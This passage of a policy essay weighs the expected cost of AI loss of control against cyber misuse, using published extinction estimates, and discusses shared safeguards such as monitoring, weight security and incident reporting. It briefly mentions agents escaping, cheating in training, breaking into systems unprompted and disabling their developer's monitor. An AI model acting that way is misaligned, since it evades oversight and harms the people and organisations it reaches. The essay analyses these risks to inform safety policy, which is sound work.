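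The result depends almost entirely on the probability. The table uses published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, each spread evenly over the period it covers, and the same $100 trillion loss throughout.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | $5 billion |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | $39 billion |
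| The example above | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| Hubinger, over 10% within a decade | Over 1% | Over $1 trillion |

The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest. Depending on which one is accepted, loss of control is either a small problem compared with cybercrime or a much larger one. Nobody has the data to settle which figure is right, so a more careful calculation would not help much.

The size of the loss is also disputable. Extinction would be a far greater loss than a year's output, while a disaster that people eventually contained might be a far smaller one. Many people would also pay more to avoid a small chance of ruin than to avoid a steady loss of equal expected value, as they do when they insure their houses.

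A government deciding how to spend its next $1 billion also needs to know how much that money would reduce each risk. Spending it on cyber defence pays for itself within a year if it cuts the $100 billion loss by 1%. Spending it on control pays for itself as quickly if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.001 percentage points. That is about a thousandth of the risk by Hubinger's estimate, but about a fifth by the superforecasters' estimate, which is a large reduction to expect from $1 billion.

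Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. A large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one with a proven remedy. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence could therefore support either side. The field may be so neglected that another researcher would achieve a great deal, or the problem may be so hard that another researcher would achieve nothing.

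Some spending would help to find out which is true. For example, developers could test whether new training methods prevent agents from cheating, and a clear result either way would improve later decisions. This makes a good case for spending more on control research now, even for people who accept the lower probabilities. Halting a training run costs far more than such tests, so it needs either a higher probability of loss of control or specific evidence about the model.

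### Measures that serve both risks

A middle position avoids much of this dispute by starting with measures that reduce both cyber misuse and loss of control. Lehane calls monitoring the most urgent place to start. A system that watches what agents do can catch a criminal's agent breaking into a bank and a company's own agent doing the same thing unprompted. Good security keeps thieves away from a model's weights and makes it harder for the model to escape. Regulators can learn about both risks from incident reports.

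Pachocki expects misuse and misalignment to become harder to tell apart, because a very capable agent trained for crime may go well beyond what its operator intended. Investigators who had to classify such an attack before responding would lose time.

Sceptics can also support most of these measures. *AI as Normal Technology* lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access its job requires) among the many ways to control AI. This agreement is a considerable practical advantage, because a law that depends on one side winning the argument about extinction may never pass.

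Reporting rules can still cover one risk better than another. OpenAI wants companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security a model bypasses without permission during development or testing, if the model gains material access to protected systems or confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an agent that disabled its own developer's monitor, since no other organisation would be affected. OpenAI says it is working on a separate framework for reporting serious misalignment, including in internal use. That framework matters more for loss of control.

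Work on loss of control and work on cyber misuse also compete for resources, even when some measures address both. OpenAI, for example, cannot use the same chips to monitor its research systems and search for jailbreaks at the same time. Alignment research can also help with one risk and not the other. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do what it is told, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to good principles in unfamiliar situations. Better goal alignment makes an agent less likely to stray from its task and attack someone, but more useful to a hacker who tells it to attack.

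The sharpest conflict is over how quickly to develop AI. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other AI. Lehane cites Brockman's "defenders window", a limited period for securing important systems before powerful attack tools become widespread. A slowdown would give researchers more time to work on control, but it could leave hospitals and banks with weaker tools against attackers who did not slow down.

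Developers can ease this conflict by treating release and training as separate decisions. They could give vetted defenders access to existing models while holding back the training of more capable ones. Defenders have plenty to do with current models, since each flaw they find still has to be repaired on every affected machine. The compromise would fail if attackers obtained a much stronger model, which would strengthen the case for faster training.

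None of the shared measures helps a clerk whose employer has replaced her with an agent that works exactly as intended, but a slower timetable might. The verified slowdown plan in *First look* lists massive job loss among the problems that more time would ease. Governments could use the extra time to set up wage insurance and retraining before large numbers of people need them.
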